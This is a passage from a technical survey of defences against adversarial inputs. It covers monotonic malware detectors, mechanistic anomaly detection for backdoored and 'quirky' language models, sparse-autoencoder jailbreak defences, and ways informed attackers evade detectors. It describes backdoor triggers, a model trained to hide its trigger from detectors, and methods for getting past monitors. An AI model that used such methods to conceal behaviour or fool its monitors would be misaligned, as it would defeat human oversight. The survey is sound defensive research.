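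f(x) + λ · (size of the change from m to x), subject to xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved feature i

The researchers labelled the results as malicious, added them to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Without the condition on conserved features, the simulated attacker can delete the harmful script. The classifier then has to learn that a file with no trace of an attack is malicious, which probably makes it worse at recognising harmless files.

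The table shows how many of the 100 test files EvadeML failed to get past each classifier.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Real files made by EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

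Fixing the conserved features helped both detectors a great deal and only slightly reduced their performance on ordinary files. The AUC stayed above 0.999 for SL2013 and was about 0.998 for Hidost, although both lost some detection at very low false positive rates. This is a better tradeoff than earlier work suggested. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that retraining on attacks had drastically increased false positives in previous studies.

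It's less clear that the automatic list is the right one. Holding only the JavaScript-related features fixed, which an expert would probably have chosen, worked better than using the full list on SL2013 but much worse on Hidost. Tong and colleagues leave open how much small differences in the list matter.

Training on EvadeML's own files looks about as good in the table only because EvadeML was also the test attack. Against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, most of the classifiers trained this way detected no attacks, while those trained with conserved features held fixed detected all of them.

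### A script the detector fails to see

Tong and colleagues also tested attacks that could evade classifiers using only conserved features. In one, reverse mimicry, the attacker inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. Some of the resulting files got past these classifiers because the script sat at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. For PDFRate, the researchers wrote an attack that hid important keywords from the feature-extraction software, and the classifier using only conserved features then caught none of the files.

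In both cases the attacker removed the feature, but the malicious script it was supposed to measure was still in the file and still worked. So the claim that an attack needs certain features depends on how well the detector reads the file, just as AmI's claim about noses depended on whether the neurons assigned to noses actually represented them.

The classifier trained on simulated attacks with the conserved features fixed still caught 98% of the disguised files, even though the disguise hid those features. It could still rely on other features, which the simulated attacks had trained it to use more carefully. At least for this attack, a short whitelist was therefore more useful as a guide for training than as the only basis for a decision.

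### Classifiers whose score can only rise

A stricter approach builds the difference between adding and removing into the classifier. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature in x′ is at least as large as in x. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If f is a score for malice and attackers can only increase the features, nothing they do will lower the score. This holds however many changes they make and however much they know about the classifier.

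A small example shows the benefit and the drawback of a monotonic detector. Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points if a program rewrites every document on the disk, adds 2 if someone has compressed the program to hide its contents, and subtracts 1 for each piece of text typical of harmless software. A monotonic detector can't subtract points, so it ignores that text. Both detectors flag any program that scores above zero.

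| Program | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, hidden by compression | 5 | 5 |
| The same ransomware with eight pieces of harmless text added | −3 | 5 |
| Legitimate encryption tool with four pieces of harmless text | −1 | 3 |

The added text defeats the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one. However, the monotonic detector also flags the encryption tool. Raising its threshold to 4 would prevent this, but the detector would then miss any ransomware that isn't compressed.

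Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. For each of 13 categories of feature from an earlier detector, they asked whether an attacker could easily change it in both directions. They dropped features such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change at will. They kept, for example, the files a program opens, because opening extra files is easy but avoiding the ones the attack needs may be hard.

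Some features only became suitable after they had changed how they were defined:

- Malware authors often use a tool called a packer to hide a program's contents. They can easily switch to another packer, so a separate feature for each one would not work. Incer and colleagues used a single feature for whether the program uses any packer.
- A program can load the same library function in two ways, and an attacker can swap one for the other. Incer and colleagues merged the two into one feature.
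- A trusted signature is evidence of innocence, so they reversed it. The feature is 1 when the signature is missing. An attacker can remove a signature, which only makes the program look more suspicious.

They accepted signatures only from signers who had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones, and then checked each signer's name by hand. Cylance lacked a short whitelist of this kind. Attackers can't get past it by copying text from a signed program, because that doesn't copy a valid signature.

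### The price in detection

Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic classifier on data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For each of five dates, they trained it on earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. It detected 61.9% of malware on average with a false positive rate of 1.0%, whereas an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points in detection the cost of security.

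That figure combines the loss from using fewer features with the loss from the monotonic rule. The ordinary classifier had all of the roughly 200,000 features, while the monotonic one had about half as many. An ordinary classifier trained on the smaller set would have shown how large each loss was, but the paper doesn't report one.

They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging any program that either one flagged. One such pair detected 73% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker who could only add features would not get those programs past it. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so an attacker might get those through.

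None of these figures come from an actual attack. The protection follows from the definition if Incer and colleagues were right about what attackers can't do. They acknowledge that a determined malware author could probably find another way to get the effect of an imported function, and argue only that this would take more effort. Microsoft likewise says that an attacker can't evade a monotonic model by adding clean features, but could by removing malicious ones.

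In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) show that the benefit of a monotonic classifier depends heavily on its features. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each classifier had detected. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, all eight attacks failed on 73.5% of the programs for a monotonic classifier built from decision trees, and on 75% for an ordinary one. The monotonic rule did not help because many EMBER features can decrease when an attacker adds material. For example, one group of features records each character's share of a file's text, so adding more of one character lowers the share of all the others.

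They then chose 40 features that are difficult for an attacker to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. No attack got past the monotonic classifiers, but the AUC was only 0.762 for the decision trees and 0.690 for a neural network. Ordinary versions trained on the same 40 features had AUCs of 0.923 and 0.899, and the attacks got past them at most 1% of the time. The monotonic rule therefore lowered the AUC and added very little protection in this test. Its guarantee is most useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the attacks here ran for only a minute each, so a stronger one might have found more weaknesses.

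Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier with suitably transformed features. The proof doesn't help much in finding such a detector, because it builds the new features from the scores of one that is already robust. But it led to a method, ERDALT, which learns from examples of attacks how to combine fragile features into ones that attackers can only increase. For instance, if an attacker can replace one function for opening files with an equivalent one, ERDALT can count the two together. It reached an AUC of 0.930, and the attacks failed on 96% of programs. An ordinary classifier did better on both measures when the researchers simply dropped every feature that a known attack had lowered. Its AUC was 0.952, and no attack succeeded.

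### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

The most thorough test so far concerns Android apps. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain why padding works so well on ordinary detectors. Linear models and most neural networks begin by adding up a contribution from every feature, so enough harmless features can cancel the malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, takes a maximum instead. A network turns each text string that describes the app, such as a permission it requests, into 200 numbers φ₁(s) to φ₂₀₀(s). The score for an app is

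score = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · (the largest φⱼ(s) among all the app's strings), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Adding a string can raise any of the 200 maximums but can't lower them, and since no weight is negative, it can't lower the score either. Both the maximums and the non-negative weights are necessary. The strongest attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against a version that took the maximum but allowed negative weights.

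The researchers used nearly 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious, and updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect detector. The strongest attacker knew everything about the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
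|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The attacker got essentially all detected malware past the ordinary detectors in the first three rows, and none past any monotonic detector. MalSets lost more points than the linear model, but it started from a much higher score and ended slightly ahead of the unprotected standard neural network. All of these scores are low, so even the best detector would miss a lot of malware or raise many false alarms.

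Some of the loss is unavoidable with a given set of features. If a harmless app has every recorded feature that a malicious app has, a monotonic detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when the detector recorded only 10,000 chosen strings, and for 3% when it used all the strings. More detailed features therefore reduce the unavoidable loss, even though they also give an attacker more things to add.

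Herzog and colleagues tested only attacks that add material, though they note that attackers can also remove or disguise features of Android apps. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem, and MalSets has no guarantee against an attacker who solves it.

### Whether the lists survive as malware changes

A list of features can also become outdated without an attack. Incer and colleagues trained both of their classifiers on data up to March 2013 and tested them on later files without retraining. The false positive rates are in brackets.

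| Files from | Monotonic, detected | Ordinary, detected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 57% (1.0%) | 68% (0.9%) |
| July 2013 | 61% (2.0%) | 71% (1.7%) |
| November 2013 | 55% (4.6%) | 67% (5.7%) |
| February 2014 | 49% (9.1%) | 58% (9.6%) |
| June 2014 | 44% (4.6%) | 47% (3.8%) |

Within 15 months, both classifiers were catching less than half the malware and raising about four times as many false alarms. Training them on data up to June 2014 brought detection back to 57% and 77%, with about 1% false positives. The judgement that attackers can add files but not easily remove them was presumably as sound in 2014 as in 2013, but the files, functions and settings that went with malware had changed.

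New features are a large part of this problem. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year, so a fixed list of features from that year cannot include them. MalSets passes each string through a general language model that places similar strings close together, which raised the F1 score of the monotonic version from 35.0 to 38.4.

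*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable features are. It checks whether each feature is significantly associated with malware or with harmless software, once in the training data and again in newer data. A feature scores 1 if it is associated with the same class both times, −1 if it switches class or has an association in only one period, and 0 if it is never associated with either class. The stability score is the average over all features. For example, if six features out of ten keep their association, one switches class, two have an association in only one period and one never has any, the score is (6 − 1 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3. Minnei and colleagues report that this score correlates with how well detectors perform.

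*McNdroid* (2026) reports that, across twenty common families of Android malware, features recorded while an app runs changed least from year to year. Features read from the app's files were also fairly stable, while those based on graphs of its structure varied more. This fits the idea that what malware has to do changes more slowly than its code. But the comparison included only families that appeared in several years, so it can't show how well a list of trusted features would work on a new family.

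*TIF* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of behaviour that carries over to another family. Airpush, a family of Android programs that push unwanted advertising, fetches adverts from a web address and displays them through a background service. A later version had to work around new restrictions in Android 8 but still did both. Hiddad, a separate family, also did both. The paper's training method, also called TIF, divides old data by date and rewards a network for relying on patterns that hold in every period. In tests on ten years of apps, this slowed the decline in performance.

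Features that stay stable for years can still be easy to fake. Minnei and colleagues' measure would have rated text from a popular game as stable evidence that an app was harmless, until attackers started copying it. Zheng and colleagues studied only natural change and left deliberate attacks for later. Herzog and colleagues tested TIF on their own data, where it had an F1 score of 39.6 on unaltered apps, slightly above MalSets. The strongest attacker then added harmless code to the malicious apps TIF had detected, and all of them got past it.

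## Language models: checking whether an output has its usual internal causes

Listing trusted features is much harder for a language model than for a face recogniser. A language model answers questions on every subject, and few people could say in advance which internal features should decide whether it calls a film review positive. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed a check that doesn't need such a list. The defender looks for an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, then flags a new input if that explanation doesn't cover the model's behaviour on it.

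### The normal reason for an output

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, a diamond always appears on camera because a real diamond is there reflecting light. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames. The model predicts the same picture as before, but the usual explanation, that the same object stayed in place, is now false. A detector should flag this case even though the predicted picture looks normal.

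The formal version starts with a number f(x) that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On the trusted data D, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes as the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose a model computes f = 2u + 3t, where u and t are internal features. On the trusted data, u varies around a mean of 1 and t is always 0, so E[f] is 2. A new input has u = 1.5 and t = 1, which gives f = 6, a deviation of 4. The change in u accounts for 1 of that and the change in t for 3, so three quarters of the deviation comes from a feature that was never active on the trusted data. For a linear model, this is ordinary attribution with the average trusted input as the reference point. In a network the features interact,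 and ARC was looking for a nonlinear equivalent.

This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which checks whether the input itself looks unusual. This check should flag an input only when the model handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input looks unusual.

It also differs from a whitelist of features that people can name, because the trusted data alone define what is normal. People don't have to name u or t, but they also have no chance to reject either as a bad reason. The defender therefore has to trust both the model's answers on D and how it reached them.

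ARC said it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. It suggested backdoors as an easier test. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a secret trigger, so it has two clearly different mechanisms, and the detector only has to recognise a triggered input when given one. Adversarial inputs are less clear-cut, because the attacker exploits whatever the model happened to learn rather than a second mechanism that someone installed.

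### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

The research group EleutherAI built a test in which the same model can reach its answers in two ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. On other tasks his rule often gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which character the model was following.

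The detectors were trained on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested on telling Alice from Bob on hard questions with names not seen in training. An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could do well by checking for the word "Alice".

Johnston and colleagues had no ARC-style explanations to work with, so they assumed that an abnormal mechanism would show up as a statistical outlier inside the model. One group of detectors reads the activity h of a layer and measures how far it lies from the trusted average μ. The main measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

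distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ records how the trusted activity varies. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activity hardly varies. An alternative compares h with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data, much as MeetSafe does.

Another group uses attribution, which comes closer to measuring what the answer depends on. It estimates how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head (a component that moves information between words) returned to its average activity. The detector then looks for an unusual pattern in those effects.

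With the nearest-neighbour measure, detectors based on activity and on attribution did about equally well on average, with AUCs of 0.846 and 0.850 on Mistral and 0.762 and 0.730 on Llama. Results differed widely between tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the average AUC over all the detectors, followed by the best detector's AUC.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864, best 1.000 | 0.932, best 1.000 |
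| Squaring | 0.962, best 0.976 | 0.971, best 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909, best 0.987 | 0.494, best 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488, best 0.760 | 0.528, best 0.741 |

Both models had learned to treat the two characters differently on all four tasks, but no detector worked on every task and model. On the population questions, the detectors easily identified Bob's answers in Mistral but performed at about chance in Llama. These questions had an unintended pattern: the correct answer was "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones. This may have made detection less accurate, although it had little effect on Mistral.

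Attribution-based detectors were weaker overall than activity-based ones. But in a research update on the same project, EleutherAI reported that attribution did notably better on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the task where activity-based detectors struggled most. Simply combining the two approaches brought no significant gain.

The successful detectors may not have detected Bob's reasoning at all. They did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would agree as on those where they would disagree (0.841 against 0.807 for activity with nearest neighbours on Mistral). The model has to identify the name as one from Bob's group before it can apply Bob's rule, and a detector that picks up this step will score well even if it picks up nothing about how the model got its answer. Adversarial inputs don't contain a name that identifies them in this way.

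EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial photographs. Its AUC was about 0.8, depending on the layer, with a standard image classifier, and no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist attacks. Attribution did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. These results are poor compared with those of ExAD or ML-LOO, and the test did not include attacks designed to fool the detector.

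### Measuring whether trusted examples account for an answer

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether a model's behaviour on trusted examples can account for its behaviour on a new one, rather than reading the model's internal activity. They use influence functions, a statistical technique that measures how far a model's results on two examples depend on the same parameters (the numbers the model learned in training).

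The procedure has three steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small random steps away from its trained parameters. A pull back towards the original keeps the copies close to it.
2. Run every copy on the trusted examples and on the new input, and record the loss, which is high when the copy gives little probability to the expected answer. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the original model's own answer stands in for it.
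3. Check whether the losses rise and fall together across the copies.

In symbols, if w stands for the parameters of a copy and ŷ for the original model's answer, then

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr_w[ loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) ]

A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the answer. Here is a made-up case with four copies.

| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted bird |
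|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted bird | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New clean bird | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Cat with a trigger for "bird" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

Copies of the network with a damaged wing detector do worse on both real birds. The network answers "bird" for the cat because of the trigger, so its loss on the cat follows a different pattern across the copies.

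Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for backdoors because an attacker has to preserve the model's ordinary performance, and so tends to use directions in parameter space that hardly affect ordinary examples. They tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the parameters on clean images, and 1,605 on images containing the backdoor trigger.

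The argument doesn't apply to adversarial inputs, because attackers don't change the model's parameters. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that many attacks exploit features the classifier also uses on ordinary pictures, then the loss on an attacked picture could track the losses on trusted members of the wrong class quite well. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method catches adversarial inputs.

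### Results on each kind of anomaly

The comparison column gives the best competing method in the same experiment. Figures are AUCs except in the first row, where the rating combines the fall in the attack's success with any loss of accuracy. A rating of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means no net benefit.

| Anomaly | Functional attribution | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Image backdoors, 25 combinations of attack and data | 0.93 | 0.83 |
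| Language model, simple trigger | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Language model, trigger is the user's profession | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Language model trained to hide the trigger from detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Unfamiliar pictures, similar to the training data | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| Unfamiliar pictures, very different from it | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| Adversarial pictures, PGD | 0.982 | – |
| Adversarial pictures, AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) | 0.972 | – |
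| Adversarial pictures, Square | 0.888 | – |
| Adversarial pictures, FGSM | 0.880 | – |
| Quirky models, addition only | 1.000 | – |

The results on language-model backdoors are less convincing than the scores alone. Every triggered prompt produced the same short hostile phrase, while the trusted examples had ordinary helpful replies. The method's score for each input depends on the loss for the model's own reply, so the method may have detected the unusual output rather than an unusual cause. A person reading the replies would also have spotted the hostile phrase. The image backdoors are a fairer test because the model labels both a triggered picture and a real aeroplane "aeroplane".

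The quirky models are also a fair test in this respect, since Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". But Keenan and colleagues tried only addition, with questions as easy as those in the trusted set. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored almost perfectly on harder addition problems. The method has not been tried on the tasks where those detectors failed, such as sentiment.

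The table's results for adversarial pictures come from a version of the method that looks at all the test pictures together. The network may process pictures from one attack in similar ways, which would make them easier to separate as a group. The detector can't use this similarity when someone submits a single altered picture. The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the detector. Square and FGSM attacks were noticeably harder to catch than PGD attacks.

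Attackers have optimised inputs to evade detectors that read a model's internal activity. Keenan and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid such detectors, but they report no attack aimed at their own. Their method might be harder to evade, since an attacker would have to control how the loss responds to changes in the model's parameters, but only a serious attempt to evade it could show that.

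The check is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics card for a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read activity. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this check only on the inputs it flags. The trusted set can be small for at least one image backdoor, where 50 pictures gave an AUC of 0.988. But the set has to be clean, since one version's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger.

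### A whitelist of sparse autoencoder features

None of these methods produces a list that a person could read. A neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of trusted neurons would mean little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate those things. It turns the activity h of one layer into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

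z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ sets weak features to zero. For one version of Google's Gemma 2, the autoencoder turns 3,584 numbers into about 16,000 features. People can often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which makes a readable whitelist seem possible again.

Johnston and colleagues recorded which autoencoder features were ever active on the trusted data, and scored each new input by how many other features it activated. On Llama, the average AUC was 0.737, against 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activity. The two methods' AUCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The defender could therefore inspect the features behind a score, but the detector drew nearly the same distinctions as the Mahalanobis distance.

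The autoencoders used in this test came from versions of the models that had not yet been taught about Alice and Bob, so they may have had no features for Bob's rules. The detector also counted every unfamiliar feature, whether or not it affected the answer. A prompt about an unfamiliar city could therefore activate new features without any change in how the model reasons. Counting only the features with a high attribution for the answer would come closer to checking what the decision rests on.

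Some of the activity also falls outside every feature, because the autoencoder never rebuilds it exactly. One way to express the unexplained share is

‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ ‖h‖²

If a layer's activity is (3, 1, 2) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 1, 1), the missing share of the squared activity is 1/14, or about 7%. In language models, this share depends on the autoencoder and the layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) add the missing part back before the model continues, but don't report its size.

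The part that the autoencoder misses can affect what the model does. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) left it out in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. With the autoencoder in a late layer of Llama, 23.9% of plain harmful requests succeeded without any attack, which they describe as a rise over the usual rate. Leaving that part out apparently removed something that helped the model refuse. A whitelist detector that checks only the named features would miss any decision that rests on the missing part.

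Autoencoders explain some models better than others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on versions of an image classifier that had been adversarially trained to different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust versions more accurately. A readable whitelist may therefore leave out less of a robust model's activity. But in EleutherAI's test, the one classifier on which the activity-based detector could find no trace of attacks was a robust one.

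### What jailbreak defences do with these features

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce harmful output that it has been trained to refuse. Two of the 2026 papers use autoencoder features to defend against jailbreaks, but neither uses a list of trusted features.

Saiyed and colleagues replace the activity of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In effect, this whitelists everything the autoencoder can express and discards the rest. Across six models, the median success rate of one strong attack fell from 55% to 19%, and another's fell from 19% to 10%. According to the main text, the attackers could optimise against the altered model, but a figure caption gives the same numbers for attacks prepared on the original model. That would be a much easier test for the defence, so it's unclear how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

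Fewer active features gave more protection. In one Gemma model, attacks prepared without the autoencoder succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active, and 21.2% when about 310 were. This suggests that the attacks relied partly on something outside the strongest features. Using fewer features also makes the leftover problem worse, because a reconstruction from 11 features is bound to be cruder than one from 310.

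The attack texts' sets of most active features overlapped more with each other (0.36 on average, where 1 means identical sets) than with those of random text (0.09). This is a better argument for a blacklist of features that attacks activate than for a whitelist.

Assogba and colleagues build such a list by comparing a harmful request on its own with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They compare the autoencoder features on the words that both versions share, and use a statistical test to pick out the features that the jailbreak consistently shifts. The defence then pushes those features back, and usually had to adjust tens to hundreds of them. On four models, this gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than the equivalent adjustment to raw activity. The advantage held for kinds of jailbreak left out of the selection and for PAIR, an attack in which another language model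 keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. Stronger settings made the models worse at following instructions.

Once the settings are fixed, though, the adjustment amounts to adding the same numbers to the layer's activity for every input. The features help determine those numbers, but the defence never checks which features are active in a particular prompt, so it makes jailbreaks less effective without detecting them.

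Detection would also require the features to be reliable, but an earlier test showed that small changes to a text can switch off features with human labels. An attacker may even be able to activate a trusted feature when the thing it stands for is absent.

### When ordinary features add up to another one

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write down what this does to a reading of any one feature. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), then the strength the network reads for feature j is

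aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can look for a combination of features that never occurs naturally and whose interference all points in the same direction.

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and stores features for the digits 5, 3 and 0 in the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). A picture that activates the features for 3 and 0, each with strength 1, produces the activity (1, 0), the same as a normal 5. The network therefore detects a 5 at full strength, and no detector that uses only this layer's activity can distinguish the two pictures. A sparse autoencoder would probably also detect a 5, because one active feature is a sparser description than two.

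Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, did almost this with a digit classifier whose features had to pass through a two-dimensional layer. They hand-drew a shape that combined a 3 with a 0, and the classifier classified it as a 5. A parallel branch of the same network, without the narrow layer, leaned towards 3. They used no pixel-level search, and each feature responded to something present in the picture.

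Such a small layer forces features to interfere, so this shows only that the problem is possible. Stevinson and colleagues used somewhat larger artificial networks, with up to 90 classes represented in 30 dimensions. The changes found by a standard attack matched those predicted from the overlaps with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They also report the predicted pattern in attacks on image classifiers, mostly ones with a deliberately narrow layer. They present interference as one sufficient cause of adversarial inputs among several.

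There is less evidence for language models. Wilkinson and Anley compared the directions of about 65,000 autoencoder features from a Gemma 2 model. On average, a feature had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. By their arithmetic, any four of those 27 neighbours at full strength would register as the feature itself. Some of the overlap must reflect similarity of meaning, as between "uncle" and "brother". They didn't attack the language model, and they also point out that an attacker would have to get the model's attention heads to bring the right features together in one place.

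If such attacks work on large models, a whitelist of single features would not stop them, because every feature involved could be on it. The defender would have to list trusted combinations instead. With 65,000 features there are about two billion pairs, and a legitimate prompt on a new subject would contain many pairs that never appeared in the trusted data.

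## What an attacker who knows the list must do, and what can be proved

An informed attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same input. Start from an input x₀ whose correct label is y. Let f(x) be the class the model chooses and s(x) the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The detector flags anything that scores above a threshold τ. With a perturbation budget of e, the attacker needs an x for which

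f(x) ≠ y, distance(x, x₀) ≤ e, and s(x) ≤ τ

An unaware attacker ignores the condition on s. For a whitelist detector, the score measures how badly the explanation of the decision fits the list:

s(x) = 1 − agreement(explanation of f at x, whitelist for the class f(x))

### Three ways past a whitelist

The attacker can alter the trusted features until they support the wrong class. The explanation is then accurate, and the decision does rest on trusted features. In the 22-feature example, this took a budget just above 0.5. The remedy is to list only features that are robust at the budget real attackers have.

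An attacker can also mislead the explanation, so that the decision still rests on something untrusted but the detector attributes it to trusted features. Some attacks do this by producing an explanation the attacker has chosen while keeping the wrong answer. Better explanations or evidence from a separate network would help, but a more robust list would not.

Finally, the attacker can use the detector's tolerance. Ordinary decisions rest partly on features outside the list, so the threshold has to allow some support from them. A detector that requires half the support to come from the list lets an attacker take the other half from anywhere. The defender can reduce this tolerance only by flagging more legitimate inputs.

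The table applies these distinctions to the defences covered so far. "Shown" means a published attack succeeded this way at least some of the time, "open" means nothing published rules it out, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

| Defence | Altering trusted features | Misleading the explanation | Using the tolerance | Informed attack published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | Open | Open | Open | No, retrying was enough |
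| UnMask | Needs visible changes | Open | Open | No |
| CausAdv | Open | Open | Open | No |
| MeetSafe | Open | – | Open | Yes, with a weak search |
| Robust and fragile codes | Shown, with very large changes | – | Open | Yes |
| ML-LOO | – | Shown | Open | Yes |
| SHAP signatures | Open | Open | Open | No |
| ExAD | – | Shown, one explanation at a time | Open | Yes, but imitating all five failed |
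| Conserved PDF features | Open if the attack can work another way | Shown, by hiding features from the software | – | Yes |
| Monotonic malware detectors | Closed to additions, open to removals | – | – | Yes, mainly additions |
| Cylance's antivirus model | Shown | – | – | Yes |
| Anomaly detectors for language models | Open | Open | Open | No |

The only firm "closed" belongs to the monotonic detectors, and it depends on an assumption about what malware authors are unable to do.

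### Ten detectors and a stronger attack

The history of similar detectors suggests that the many "open" entries will not be hard to exploit. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. None checked a whitelist, but several looked for unusual activity inside the network, as MeetSafe and the language-model detectors do.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knew both. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The attacker who knew both the design and the parameters evaded all ten.

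The table shows how much larger the changes had to be for five of these detectors. A change's size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values.

| What the detector uses | Pictures | Average change without detector | Average change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that looks at the picture | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
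| A second network that reads internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How typical the last hidden layer's activity is | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Whether the answer survives switching off random units | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People could begin to notice the changes in the last two rows. On CIFAR-10, switching off random units made the change an attacker needed about five times larger, but it was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

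Some apparent signs of an attack had little to do with attacks in general. One detector worked on handwritten digits because ordinary attacks altered the pixels at the border, which are almost always black in real images of digits. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. The detector that measured how typical the activity was scored 80% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures as more typical than the originals.

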